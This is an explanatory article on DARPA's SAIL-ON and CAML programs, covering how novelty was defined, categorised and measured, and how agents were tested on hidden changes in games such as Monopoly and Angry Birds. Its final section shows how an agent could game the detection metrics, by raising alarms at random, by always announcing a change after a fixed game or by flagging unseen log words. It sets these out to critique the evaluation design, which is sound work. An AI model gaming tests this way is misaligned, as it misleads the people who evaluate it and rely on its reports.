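# DARPA's research on AI that recognizes novel situations and knows its own limits, compared with what AI alignment needs

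## What DARPA asked of the two programs

Machine-learning systems often perform worse when conditions differ from those reflected in their training data, usually without warning. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a scan of a disease absent from its training data as one of the diseases it was trained on. In early 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense, announced two programs on this problem. Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) funded work on agents (software that acts in an environment) that could detect an unforeseen change and adjust to it. Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) funded work on systems that could estimate how well they would do a task and report the estimate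 to the people working with them.

A driverless car can illustrate the ideas behind both programs. Suppose its developers trained it mostly on dry roads in daylight, and its owner takes it out on a wet night. Engineers call this difference between training conditions and the conditions in use a distribution shift. Reflections spoil the camera image, and pedestrians become visible later than they would in daylight. If the software has no way to measure how unusual the scene is, it keeps classifying objects as before.

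The car's competence is how well it does a given task under given conditions, here telling a person from an object at night in the rain. Competence self-assessment is the car's own estimate of its competence. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success, so claims made with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. A system can be well calibrated on average and still mislead. Suppose nine trips in ten are dry, and the car identifies objects correctly 99 percent of the time on dry roads and 59 percent of the time on wet ones. If it always states 95 percent confidence, that matches its average accuracy but greatly overstates its accuracy on wet roads, so passengers on a wet night are not warned of the danger.

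Jiangying Zhou, the program manager who launched CAML, used a similar case in DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the announcement of the program. A rider has to choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One reports that it can tell people from objects in such weather with 90 percent accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99 percent accuracy over fewer than 100 attempts. Zhou left the choice to the rider. If the figures are plain tallies, the less experienced car has made one mistake in 67 to 99 attempts. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for its true accuracy then begins at 92 to 95 percent, while the interval for the experienced car ends at about 92 percent. The numbers therefore slightly favor the car with the shorter record, but only if its earlier rainy nights resembled this one, which can't be determined from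 its success rate. A car that had never encountered standing water would need some way to detect that it was new.

### SAIL-ON

DARPA announced SAIL-ON on 14 February 2019. Its program manager, Ted Senator of the Defense Sciences Office, explained the aim in DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019) with the example of a chess game whose rules change partway through. The board might grow, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the goal might become capturing all the opponent's pawns. A person would notice the change and play differently, but a chess program would keep using its old methods until someone retrained it.

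The military interest was in changes in weather and terrain and in surprise moves by an adversary. Senator granted that self-driving cars had become good at handling rare events, but they had learned this from data covering tens of millions of miles of driving, on roads with known rules. He thought it impractical to collect comparable data for military vehicles traveling off-road in hostile territory, and even less practical for autonomous systems in the air or at sea. An agent would therefore have to recognize that the world had changed, characterize the change, adapt its response, and update its model of the world, all without a large new data set.

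The full call for proposals followed on 15 March. In DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the agency defined novelty as a situation that violates an implicit or explicit assumption about agents, the environment or their interactions, and it attached a draft hierarchy of the kinds of novelty for the research teams to correct. It also went through the main traditions of AI and gave a reason why each had failed to cope:

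- Expert systems, which encode specialists' knowledge as rules, were brittle, and they cost too much to update every time the world changed.
- Case-based reasoning was supposed to adapt past solutions to present situations. In practice it became a way of looking up similar cases, without the adaptation.
- Transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned on one task for another, needs careful engineering, and engineers do that work before they deploy the system. Nothing transfers while it is in use.
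- Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, is highly sensitive to changes in its input too small for a person to see.

The agency was also unimpressed by the celebrated game players AlphaGo Zero, which played Go, and Libratus, which played poker. Such programs generate many training games, all with the same rules. The closest existing work was open-set classification, in which a classifier learns to flag items that belong to none of its classes, such as letters mixed into a set of handwritten digits. DARPA accepted that these techniques worked with reasonable accuracy but objected that they covered only well-defined tasks of this sort. They could not handle a change of goal or environment in the middle of a task.

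The agency offered no measurements to support these brief verdicts, and a funder announcing a new program has some reason to describe the field as stuck. DARPA's complaint about testing is easier to check and probably mattered more. Researchers who claimed that a system could handle novelty had usually invented the novelties themselves, so the system's designer knew what was coming. The field also had no agreed measure of how novel a situation was. The structure of SAIL-ON follows closely from these two objections.

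DARPA planned 42 months of work in three phases. The first would spend 18 months building the infrastructure and first capabilities, and two optional 12-month phases would then take on harder challenges. DARPA divided the work into three technical areas that would run in parallel.

*Novelty characterization and generation.* Each team in this area took one domain, such as a board game, a video game, image recognition or driving, for which a competent AI system already existed. The team had to write software that inserted progressively harder novelties into the domain, at every level of the hierarchy. DARPA preferred generators with unpredictable output to ones that picked from a long list of prepared situations, so that the agents' designers could not guess the novelties in advance. The teams also had to maintain the hierarchy together, deliver a revised version every six months, and work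 out how to quantify novelty.

The teams working on open-world capabilities built the agents. Each agent had to work in several of the program's domains, which made it harder to win by tuning a system to one game. DARPA proposed to score detection and response separately and to plot both against the number of novel examples the agent had seen, such as the number of poker hands since sevens became wild. It published example metrics and let each team set its own target and stretch goals. DARPA also accepted that an agent might need help, such as a message that a change had occurred, although an agent that needs this message has skipped the first of Senator's four steps. It asked proposers to explain how they would reduce or remove the need for help.

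*Evaluation and transition.* A government team from federally funded research centers and government laboratories would independently check the agents and adapt them to a military application as the program's capstone. In phase 1, the team would set criteria for choosing the application. In phase 2, it would build a novelty generator for the application, and in phase 3 it would improve the generator and run the evaluation.

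DARPA selected ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, according to Holder, Senator and colleagues. The program put a firewall between the two groups so that neither the agents nor their designers would know the novelties. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in the final hierarchy, in three domains and in a separate military-relevant one.

SAIL-ON was part of a wider expansion of AI research at DARPA. In *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), a request to Congress dated the same month as the solicitation, the agency raised its planned basic-research spending for fiscal year 2020 from $414.0 million to $432.3 million and attributed the increase to AI. One of its plans for 2019 was to start work on systems that handle "unknown unknowns gracefully" without first solving AI as a whole. That description fits SAIL-ON, although it does not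 name the program. Other DARPA programs addressed related weaknesses. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception dealt with inputs altered by an attacker, and Learning with Less Labels included algorithms that would tolerate a mismatch between training data and operating data. Such a mismatch is distribution shift in the statistical sense. SAIL-ON's definition of novelty is broader because it also includes changes in the rules or goal of a task.

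### CAML

DARPA announced CAML on 31 January 2019, two weeks before SAIL-ON, from the same office. It posted the solicitation on 19 February, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*. Zhou presented the program as a matter of trust between people and machines. Teammates rely on one another because they know roughly what each can do, but people working with an autonomous system lack that knowledge when a change in light or weather alters its abilities. Zhou wanted operators to know when to let a machine work alone, when to supervise it, and which of several machines to send.

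DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a published summary of the solicitation, gives the second, more practical part of the agency's argument. Users learn a conventional machine's limits from verification and validation, the testing engineers do before it enters service. A learning system develops behavior that its builders did not specify, and it may operate in more situations than anyone can test. The agency therefore judged that it was becoming unrealistic for users to rely on advance testing. Operators compensated by supervising everything the machine did, which was a poor use of people. If the machine could describe its own abilities, a commander could choose the right machine for a mission and decide how much autonomy to give it.

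CAML had four technology areas:

- *Self-knowledge of experiences*: a learning system keeps a memory of the conditions it has met. Its designers specify some of the categories beforehand, and the system discovers others for itself.
- *Self-knowledge of task strategies*: the system analyzes its own behavior, reduces it to general patterns and identifies what those patterns depend on. The agency's example of a result was the rule "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly."
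- *Competency-aware learning*: the system combines its record of experience with its task strategies and produces "competency statements", descriptions in human terms of what it will do and how well it expects to do it.
- *Capability demonstrations*: the contractors show the results on military platforms.

These areas depend on one another, as the example of the two cars shows. A report of 99 percent accuracy in the rain requires a record of which past drives were rainy. For the report to be useful, the car must also have found out for itself that rain affects its accuracy. An outside observer could keep the record, but working out which conditions matter is harder, because a neural network contains no list of them.

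The plan allowed three years for research and one for the demonstrations. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* reported four contracts worth $20.9 million in all. SRI International won $4.7 million and Raytheon BBN Technologies $6 million in late September 2019, and Teledyne Scientific & Imaging won $5.4 million and BAE Systems $4.9 million on 10 October. Universities also took part on a smaller scale. Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project*, for example, was a grant of $135,030 that ran from January 2021 to November 2022. Zhou had left, or at least was no longer the public contact, by March 2023, when DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), an entry on the website of the Pentagon's office for operational testing, listed Lael Rudd as project lead.

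The published summary of the solicitation gives objectives but no numerical targets. The full solicitation may have set some, but without them an outsider cannot tell how accurate a system's self-assessment had to be for DARPA to count it as a success. SAIL-ON is easier to judge in this respect because DARPA published its approach to scoring at the start.

The two programs also differed in who was supposed to respond to a problem. A SAIL-ON agent was supposed to detect the change and deal with it unaided, which DARPA described as the machine going through the military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting by itself. A CAML system was supposed to inform a person, who would then decide what to do. The programs still needed much of the same technology, including novelty detection. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* reported that BAE Systems'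 first software release under CAML, developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was MindfuL, a tool that detects when a learning system has entered an environment it was not trained for.

### How the programs ended

SAIL-ON ran from 2019 to 2023. Its official page, DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, gives the original aims and a notice that the program is complete, but no results. The article by Holder and colleagues comes closest to an account by the agency, because the manager who ran the program helped to write it. It covers the program's test domains, scoring methods and several lessons, including that hiding the novelties from the agents' designers also made the results hard for peer reviewers to verify. Holder and colleagues do not review the results in full, and they state that their views are not DARPA policy. They report no case of an armed service adopting a SAIL-ON agent. This counts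 little against the program, because DARPA funded it as basic research, the earliest stage in the Pentagon's budget, and encouraged teams to release their work as open source.

The official record for CAML is thinner. Contracts signed in autumn 2019 and a four-year plan suggest that the program ended in autumn 2023, but its page, DARPA's *CAML*, gives no closing date. The page carries the same notice of completion but does not mention whether the demonstrations on military platforms took place. There appears to be no public official account of CAML's results or of any later military use. The public evidence of its achievements consists of separate experiments that the contractors and university groups chose and published themselves, with no independent evaluation across the program like the one SAIL-ON had.

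AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, care about detecting novelty because good behavior in training is weak evidence of how a system will behave in conditions that training did not cover. They care about competence self-assessment because people who cannot check all of a system's work need to know when to rely on it, and a confident but wrong self-assessment could leave them worse off than none.

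## How novelty was defined and classified

In the SAIL-ON solicitation, a novelty violates assumptions in "an agent's model of the external world", so whether something is novel depends on the agent. For example, a nine-column chess board would be novel to a program with an eight-column board built into its code, but not to one that reads the number of columns at the start of each game.

Some of these assumptions are implicit, so DARPA listed exposing those in existing AI systems as one of the main challenges for the teams that built novelty generators. DARPA's definition of novelty could not provide a list of possible novelties or a scale for ranking them. The agency wanted the program to produce both, as part of an accepted theory of novelty with measures of how much difficulty each kind causes an AI system.

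### Novelty as a change in the environment

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019), presented at the AAAI conference in 2020, treats novelty as a sudden, unannounced and reasonably lasting change in the environment. Its example is an unmanned underwater vehicle, built for coastal water near the surface, that enters a new region. There, unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent can wear down its batteries. The vehicle has to work out from limited experience when conditions changed and how to revise its knowledge to perform acceptably again.

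The change has to last because Langley is interested in long-term learning rather than brief adjustments. Most of the vehicle's knowledge remains valid, so relearning everything would be too slow. He proposes four components: one carries out the task, one compares observations with expectations, one identifies which piece of knowledge is wrong, and one repairs it.

Langley classifies changes by first describing what an environment contains:

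- Space and time, including properties that vary from place to place, such as salinity and light.
- Structures, meaning physical objects and the contents of agents' memories.
- Processes, such as motion, chemical reactions, perception and the effects of an agent's actions.
- Constraints, which include physical laws and also the goals and social norms of other agents.

A novelty is a transformation of one of these elements. A current might reverse, a new species might appear, or the organizers of a race might change its rules. Langley offers this as an outline, without a formal notation, but he derives testable hypotheses from it. Agents should recover more easily from changes in categories and attributes than from changes in interactions and capabilities. A global change, such as a thicker ocean, should hurt performance more than a local one, but agents should recover from it faster because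 it affects more of their actions and so gives them more data.

Langley's definition of the learning problem covers only changes that degrade performance. He points out that a new landscape color may not affect how well a robot collects objects. Whether a change matters therefore depends on the task as well as the environment.

### Novelty as a departure from experience

*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, a DARPA-funded 2021 paper by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, argues that a theory like Langley's, which constructs new worlds by transforming old ones, must be incomplete, because any set of worlds and transformations that someone can enumerate is by definition a closed world. The paper proposes a test for novelty instead of a method for generating it, just as the equation of a circle determines whether a point lies on the circle without anyone having to draw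 it. The objection is sound about completeness, but SAIL-ON still needed a way to generate novelties, because its evaluators had to present them to the agents. Boult and colleagues accept that a model that generates novelties can be consistent with their definition.

Their framework has four parts:

1. The world state, *w*, contains everything relevant to the task, including things the agent cannot sense.
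2. A perceptual operator, *P*, converts the world state into an observation, *x* = *P*(*w*). It stands for the sensors and any processing outside the agent.
3. The agent's recognition function, *f*, takes the observation and the agent's current internal state and returns a new internal state and an action.
4. The experience record, *E*, holds the world states the agent has encountered so far. It is separate from the agent's memory, so it includes states the agent has forgotten.

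Two dissimilarity functions compare a new world state, *w*′, with the states in this record. One compares the states themselves, and the other compares them as they appear through the sensors. Each returns zero for states that are equivalent for the task and a larger number for states that differ more. The user sets a threshold, δ, for each function. This gives three basic kinds of novelty:

- *World novelty*: D_world(*w*, *w*′) > δ_world for every *w* in *E*.
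- *Observation novelty*: D_obs(*w*, *w*′) > δ_obs for every *w* in *E*.
- *Agent novelty*: *f* cannot match the observation to any known internal state, or assigns it to a state reserved for unfamiliar inputs.

Agent novelty has no dissimilarity function because it depends only on the output of the agent's recognition function. If an image classifier labels a scan of an unknown disease as a familiar disease, there is no agent novelty, however unusual the scan is.

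Boult and colleagues' definition also differs from DARPA's. If a car has driven on ice once but its model retained nothing about ice, the next icy road is novel by DARPA's definition because it violates the model's assumptions. It is not a world novelty for Boult and colleagues, because ice is already in the record.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, a preprint of the same work, name the main combinations:

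- Unanimous novelty is present at all three levels, so the agent correctly detects it.
- Imperceptible novelty exists in the world but produces observations like those the agent has already had. A camera might show a road with an invisible film of oil as an ordinary road. The agent cannot react to the novelty directly.
- Ignored novelty exists in the world or the observation, but the agent does not register it. The misclassified scan is an example.
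- Faux novelty appears in the observation or the agent's internal state although the world contains nothing new. A transmission glitch in the image of a familiar scene would produce it.

The framework measures the harm a novelty does separately from these labels, using regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. Regret has three versions, for the agent, the observation and the world. Observation regret compares the agent with the best agent that sees the same data, while only an oracle with access to the true state of the world can compute world regret. A world novelty that causes almost no regret is *managed*, whether or not the agent noticed it. A novelty is a *nuisance* when world regret and observation regret differ significantly.

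Boult and colleagues applied the definitions to CartPole, a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not gravity, the pole's length or the force of its own push. To compare an altered CartPole world with the original, the researchers took the states that arose in the altered world and the pushes that would be optimal in the original. They calculated the next observation under each world's physics and averaged the squared difference. This makes a change in gravity detectable, even though the agent cannot observe gravity directly, because the pole moves differently.

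Dissimilarity increased as the force of the push moved away from the value the agent assumed, and it also increased with a constant sideways force on the cart. Over a reasonable range, the agent balanced the pole just as well when the push, gravity or the pole's length had changed, even though its internal simulation still used the old values. The sideways force reduced its performance because it changed which way the agent should push. Dissimilarity was therefore a poor guide to how much a change harmed performance. This result comes from one very simple simulated problem, but it is enough to show that a measure of novelty need not measure difficulty.

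Zero regret means that no available action would have been better, so a novelty with zero regret can still be harmful. If the sideways force is stronger than the agent's push, the pole will eventually fall whatever the agent does. When both possible pushes lead to failure, they incur the same loss, and the formula gives zero regret although the agent has failed its task. This is a weakness in Boult and colleagues' claim that a capable agent can ignore a novelty with zero regret without losing performance.

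The framework also leaves many choices to whoever applies it. Only an oracle can establish world novelty, and a deployed agent also lacks the true observation function. Each choice of functions and thresholds produces a different theory, so any task has infinitely many possible theories. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021), for example, treats new characters, writers and backgrounds as world novelties, and it equates agent novelty with perceptual novelty by taking the predicted label as the agent's state. The framework's main benefit is that researchers have to state such choices openly.

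### The eight types of novelty

SAIL-ON's evaluators still needed categories to test agents on more than one kind of novelty. According to Langley, an early program presentation listed nine kinds: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. The final hierarchy, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess, has eight types in three categories. Each type covers new classes, attributes or representations of the thing it describes.

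| Category | Type | What the novelty concerns | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things that do not act by choice | The board has more columns |
| Single entities | Agents | Things that act by choice | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Single entities | Actions | The behavior of external agents | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
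| Multiple entities | Interactions | Behavior that affects several entities | An agent that captures a piece also loses one |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Elements independent of specific entities | All pieces shift forward one square every three turns |
| Complex phenomena | Goals | The objectives of external agents | To win, a player must capture one of each type of piece |
| Complex phenomena | Events | Series of changes that do not each result directly from an agent's choice | Captured pieces return after a delay |

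By definition, the "goals" type covers changes in the objectives of external agents, not in the agent's own objectives. The chess example fits awkwardly, because a new winning condition would presumably apply to both players. But the program is still supposed to win, and only what counts as a win has changed. The hierarchy has no type for a change in what the agent itself pursues, so it does not cover goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

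The final list also has no separate type for changes to the agent's own abilities. Langley had matched "capabilities" in the earlier list to control processes, which include the effects of an agent's actions on its own body. In the final list, "actions" refers only to the behavior of others. Evaluators could perhaps classify a weakened motor as a change to an object or the environment.

### Measuring difficulty in advance

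DARPA had asked for measures of difficulty as well as categories. With a reliable measure, evaluators could have compared the difficulty of novelties in Monopoly and image recognition, and military users would have known which changes to worry about.

In *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), Doctor, Task and colleagues separated complexity from difficulty. Complexity describes the space of possibilities in a domain, while difficulty is the challenge that a particular novelty poses within that space. They also divided complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists whether or not an agent is present, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's goals, plans and skills. They reasoned that a measure based on only one part would be skewed.

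Their example of why this matters is an underwater vehicle whose developers had tested its planning system in a simulator, where every change in the sensor readings reflected a meaningful change in the world. In the open sea, noise could produce many different readings of the same situation. Such a vehicle can keep reporting discrepancies and replanning until it freezes or drifts off course. The developers solved the problem by grouping the readings into coarser ranges before passing them to the planner. The vehicle's task was the same in both settings, but the sea was a more complex domain.

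In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) proposed three families of measures, dimensionality, sparsity and diversity, and demonstrated them in case studies of action, perception and data science. They suggested that such measures could make it possible to predict difficulty. They defined novelty more broadly than Langley did, as any element of the environment that was absent from the agent's training. A change in the color of the chess pieces would therefore count as novel even if it had no effect on play.

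Joshua Alspector, a co-author of the Boult framework, separately proposed measuring novelty by comparing the agent's skill programs, as strings of bits, before and after it adapts. This requires the adapted program, so it cannot make forecasts for an agent that has not yet adapted.

After the program ended, Holder and colleagues conceded that there was no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance and no clear set of variables that determined it. Difficulty also depended heavily on the agent's abilities. SAIL-ON teams labeled novelties easy, medium or hard, but these labels did not provide the quantitative theory that DARPA had made an explicit goal. Developers still have to test a particular system to learn which unfamiliar situations will make it fail.

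### Questions the program left open

Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame and a co-author of the Boult framework, reviewed the lessons of SAIL-ON in a talk, *Open Issues in Open World Learning*. The first issue he named was the need for better theories of novelty. He asked whether anyone could reconcile the environmental account, which he associated with Langley, with an agent-centered account, which he traced to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. For Kuhn, novelty occurs when an observer perceives something new to that observer. A century-old chess opening can be novel in this sense to a program that has never faced it, although nothing in chess has changed.

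The Boult framework includes both the world and the agent, but it mainly records where they agree or disagree. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) goes further by merging the framework's three spaces into one. Its definition works only if the designer chooses a space and dissimilarity measure that capture the novelty of interest, so the designer still has to decide what counts as a difference.

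Scheirer also asked whether a hierarchy of novelty has any theoretical basis. The work on complexity suggests that the reasons for using one were mostly practical. Doctor and colleagues distinguish theories, which can describe anything conceivable, from categories, which cover a subset that is practically important and scientifically useful. On this view, the eight types are a reasonable checklist for testing, but good results on all of them would not show that an agent can handle novelty in general.

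He also asked whether any existing theory makes predictions that could guide the design of agents. He thought detecting novelty was of little use by itself, because an agent also has to separate the novelties that matter from those it can ignore. Regret is supposed to make that distinction, but someone has to choose the threshold. If it is too strict, the agent overlooks real problems, and if it is too loose, the agent reacts to harmless changes.

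*Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024) classifies the ability to learn in open worlds instead of the novelties. It distinguishes weak, semi-strong and strong forms of this ability and argues that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning that it withstands an adverse event, adapts quickly and becomes better at handling similar events in future, as the immune system does. SAIL-ON's trials could not establish antifragility because each introduced a novelty that then persisted. A trial could show whether an agent recovered from that change, but not whether it had become better at handling the next one.

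## How SAIL-ON tested agents on changes they had not been told about

Nobody could calculate in advance how hard a novelty would be, so SAIL-ON's evaluators had to test agents on it to find out. The results would mean little if the designers had prepared their agent for that particular change, or if the agent had guessed that a change was coming. The test procedure guarded well against the first problem but less well against the second.

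### Keeping the novelties secret

Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe how the firewall between evaluators and agent designers worked for Monopoly in the program's early years. Their simulator, GNOME, came with a public novelty generator that agent teams could use to test themselves. The evaluators used a separate, unreleased generator for the real tests. Their test library held about 45 to 50 novelties of varying expected difficulty.

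In one public example, the number of dice rises from two to between three and five. A player then moves at least three spaces, so nobody can go from Park Place to the next property, Boardwalk, in one move. Owning a group of adjacent properties becomes less profitable, while the four railroads, which lie far apart, remain a good source of income. Another example extends each of the two tax spaces to cover five spaces, which favors players who keep cash in reserve.

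How much a change matters can depend on small details. In Monopoly, a player must own every property of a color before building on any of them. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build there without buying Park Place. If both turn lime green, play is unchanged.

The number of examples that designers saw seems to have varied between domains. In their *OpenMIND* slides, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, one of the agent teams, mention a very small set of examples of different types, followed by tests on novelties the team had never seen. They call this a single-blind evaluation. Kejriwal and Thomas call their own arrangement "double-blind", but the evaluators knew which novelty they were inserting, so it was closer to what is usually called single-blind.

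Some of the protection depended on trusting designers. Agents could use their prior model of the game and anything a player could observe, but Kejriwal and Thomas asked designers not to exploit accidental clues in the software. For instance, an agent could catch many novelties by flagging any word in the game log that it had not seen before, without understanding how those novelties affect play. The evaluators also ran each agent before the formal test to make sure that it did not crash. From time to time they released small sets of novelties they had already used, so that teams could learn from their mistakes before the next evaluation.

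### One trial, step by step

Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (2022), set out a general protocol that Holder and colleagues cite for the program's method:

1. The agent trains only on normal games.
2. A trial begins with more normal games. The agent does not know how many there will be, and it gets one attempt at each game, in a fixed order.
3. At some point, the evaluators introduce the novelty, and it remains in every later game of the trial. The agent knows that a trial contains only one change, but not when the change will come.
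4. After each game, the evaluators record the agent's score and its stated probability that the world has changed. The agent also declares a threshold, and a probability above that threshold counts as an alarm.
5. At the end of the trial, the evaluators reset the agent to its initial state, which erases everything it has learned. They then run more trials with the same novelty.

The reset ensures that every trial tests the same agent, without experience of the novelty from earlier trials. The hidden change point prevents the agent from waiting for a particular game. In Monopoly, according to Kejriwal and Thomas, the evaluators varied the change point within a narrow range. In their example of a 40-game trial, novelty begins in game 10. The evaluators could also vary the novelty itself from game to game, for example by drawing a new number of dice each time.

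A low score after the change could simply mean that the game had become harder. The evaluators therefore ran a baseline agent, which plays the normal game well but has no mechanism for adapting. Pinto and colleagues, who worked with the video game Angry Birds, found no single best player to use as the baseline, so they averaged the scores of three entrants from an annual Angry Birds competition for AI systems.

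In Monopoly, baseline agents also served as the opponents. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes trials of 100 games against three of them, programmed by the evaluation team. A change that hurts the opponents more than the tested agent raises that agent's win rate even if it has learned nothing. The paper's agent won 76 percent of games without novelty and 94 percent under one group of novelties. The difference could come from better play, weaker opponents or both.

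### Measuring detection

An ideal agent raises an alarm immediately after the change and never before it. Pinto and colleagues argue that the usual measures of a classifier, such as accuracy, do not capture this. Balanced accuracy, for instance, averages the success rates on normal and changed games. An agent that raises the alarm in every game and one that never raises it both score 0.5, although neither can tell a changed game from a normal one.

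They propose counting whole trials instead. A *correctly detected trial* has no alarm before the change and at least one after it:

CDT = correctly detected trials / all trials

Any alarm before the change disqualifies the trial, whether it comes one game early or ten. A low CDT can therefore mean that the agent missed the change or that it gave false alarms. To separate these cases, Pinto and colleagues offer an additional measure:

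False-alarm rate = trials with at least one alarm before the change / all trials

They suggest it only for cases where the distinction matters. By 2025, Holder and colleagues listed it as one of the program's three standard detection measures, called FP for false positives.

The remaining measure is delay, the average number of changed games an agent plays before its first alarm. It covers only correctly detected trials, so an agent that misses most changes can still have a short delay. Pinto and colleagues leave out the game in which the alarm comes, but *NovPhy* (2023), a later Angry Birds test bed, includes it, so its delays are one game longer for the same behavior. The builders of SAIL-ON's simulated military scenario planned to use the 2022 definitions, according to *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023).

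### Measuring performance after the change

Two things can be worth knowing about an agent's performance after a change. One is whether it plays as well as a good agent did before, and the other is whether it plays better than an agent that does not adapt. The program had a measure for each, but the formula for the first changed while its name, *novelty reaction performance* (NRP), stayed the same. Let A be the average score of the agent under test and B the average score of the baseline:

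| Measure | Formula | Value if both scores are equal |
|---|---|---|
| NRP in Pinto and colleagues | A after / (B before + A after) | 0.5 |
| NRP in Holder and colleagues | A after / B before | 1 |
| ANRP in Pinto and colleagues, APTI in Holder and colleagues | A at the end / (B at the end + A at the end) | 0.5 |
| DNRP in Pinto and colleagues | A at the end / (A just after the change + A at the end) | 0.5 |

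NRP is a share in the 2022 version and a ratio in the 2025 version, so a score of 0.5 means full recovery in 2022 but half the baseline's old performance in 2025. A share *s* converts to a ratio of *s* / (1 − *s*), but the conversion is only approximate when *s* is an average over many trials.

ANRP (asymptotic novelty reaction performance) compares the two agents on the last games of the trial, after the tested agent has had time to adapt. Holder and colleagues use the same formula under the name *performance task improvement* and apply it to the last 10 percent of changed games (APTI), the first 10 percent, and all of them. Using a share is sensible because the baseline may score almost nothing after a change, which would make a ratio enormous. DNRP (double-ended novelty reaction performance) compares the tested agent with itself to show whether it improved during the changed games.

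Pinto and colleagues sort novelties into three groups to explain why ANRP is needed. After a *hazard*, even the best agents score lower than the baseline did in the normal game. After a *bonus* they can score higher, and after a *neutral* novelty they can score about the same. NRP therefore stays below 0.5 for any hazard, however well an agent adapts. ANRP corrects for this by comparing the agent's score with the baseline's on the same changed games.

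### What the Angry Birds trials showed

Pinto and colleagues tested two agents, A and B, on 18 novelties, with 50 trials for each. Each trial had 10 to 20 normal games and 100 changed ones. They report detection results for ten combinations of agent and novelty, chosen to show how the measures behave, so the figures below do not represent the agents' average performance.

| Detector | CDT | Trials with a false alarm | Average delay in games |
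|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B, novelty 8 | 54% | 0% | 52.9 |
| Agent B, novelty 1 | 60% | 0% | 44.3 |
| Agent B, novelty 7 | 74% | 2% | 39.2 |
| Agent B, novelty 13 | 96% | 2% | 28.4 |
| Agent B, novelty 15 | 100% | 0% | 8.3 |
| Agent B, novelty 14 | 100% | 0% | 4.3 |
| Random alarms, 10 normal games (own calculation) | 71% | 18% | 33.7 |
| Random alarms, 20 normal games (own calculation) | 58% | 33% | 33.7 |

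The last two rows do not come from Pinto and colleagues. They are a calculation of how a detector that knows nothing about the game would score if it raised an alarm with probability *p* = 0.02 after every game. With *n* normal games and *m* changed ones, the chance of no alarm in the normal games is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one alarm in the changed games is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. The expected CDT is the product of the two:

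CDT = (1 − *p*)^*n* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*]

For *n* = 10 and *m* = 100, this is 0.817 × 0.867, or about 71 percent. For *n* = 20, it is 0.668 × 0.867, or about 58 percent. The false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When the first alarm comes after the change, it comes after about 34 changed games on average.

Random alarms with 10 normal games look better than Agent B did on novelties 8 and 1 if only CDT and delay are considered. This happens because the changed games greatly outnumber the normal ones, so an alarm at a random moment usually comes after the change. With 50 normal and 50 changed games, no detector that fires with a constant probability could exceed a CDT of 25 percent.

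Agent B's low false-alarm rate shows that its CDT of 54 percent on its worst novelty was a real response to the change. It gave two false alarms in the 300 trials shown. A random detector that gave a false alarm in 2 percent of trials, the worst rate in Agent B's rows, would have a CDT of only about 12 percent with 15 normal games.

That response was sometimes brief. Pinto and colleagues also report recall, the proportion of changed games in which the agent reported a change. For Agent B on novelty 8, recall was 4 percent. If the agent had kept reporting the change after its first alarm, recall would have been about 25 percent, so its stated probability must often have dropped below the threshold again. Pinto and colleagues assume that an agent's alarm stays on once raised. They suggest a stricter measure for agents whose alarms do not, but their results do not include it. An operator who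 saw the alarm stop after a few games might reasonably conclude that the problem had gone away.

Musliner and colleagues removed a "semi-random" detector from their Angry Birds agent, and both its CDT and its false-alarm rate fell. They concluded that false positives had helped CDT because the evaluation was biased toward novelty. False positives here are alarms raised without a good reason, and they count as correct detections if they happen to come after the change.

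Designers who know the format of a trial could exploit it further. With 10 to 20 normal games per trial, an agent that ignored the game and always announced a change after game 21 would have a CDT of 100 percent and no false alarms. If every number of normal games in that range were equally likely, its average delay would be five games, shorter than Agent B's on all but one of the novelties shown. Keeping the change point secret prevents this only while designers do not know its range, and a narrow range is easier to guess. Trials without a change would expose such an agent. Musliner and colleagues say that novelty arrived in "some trials", which implies that the program's evaluations included unchanged ones, but every trial in the Angry Birds experiment contained a change.

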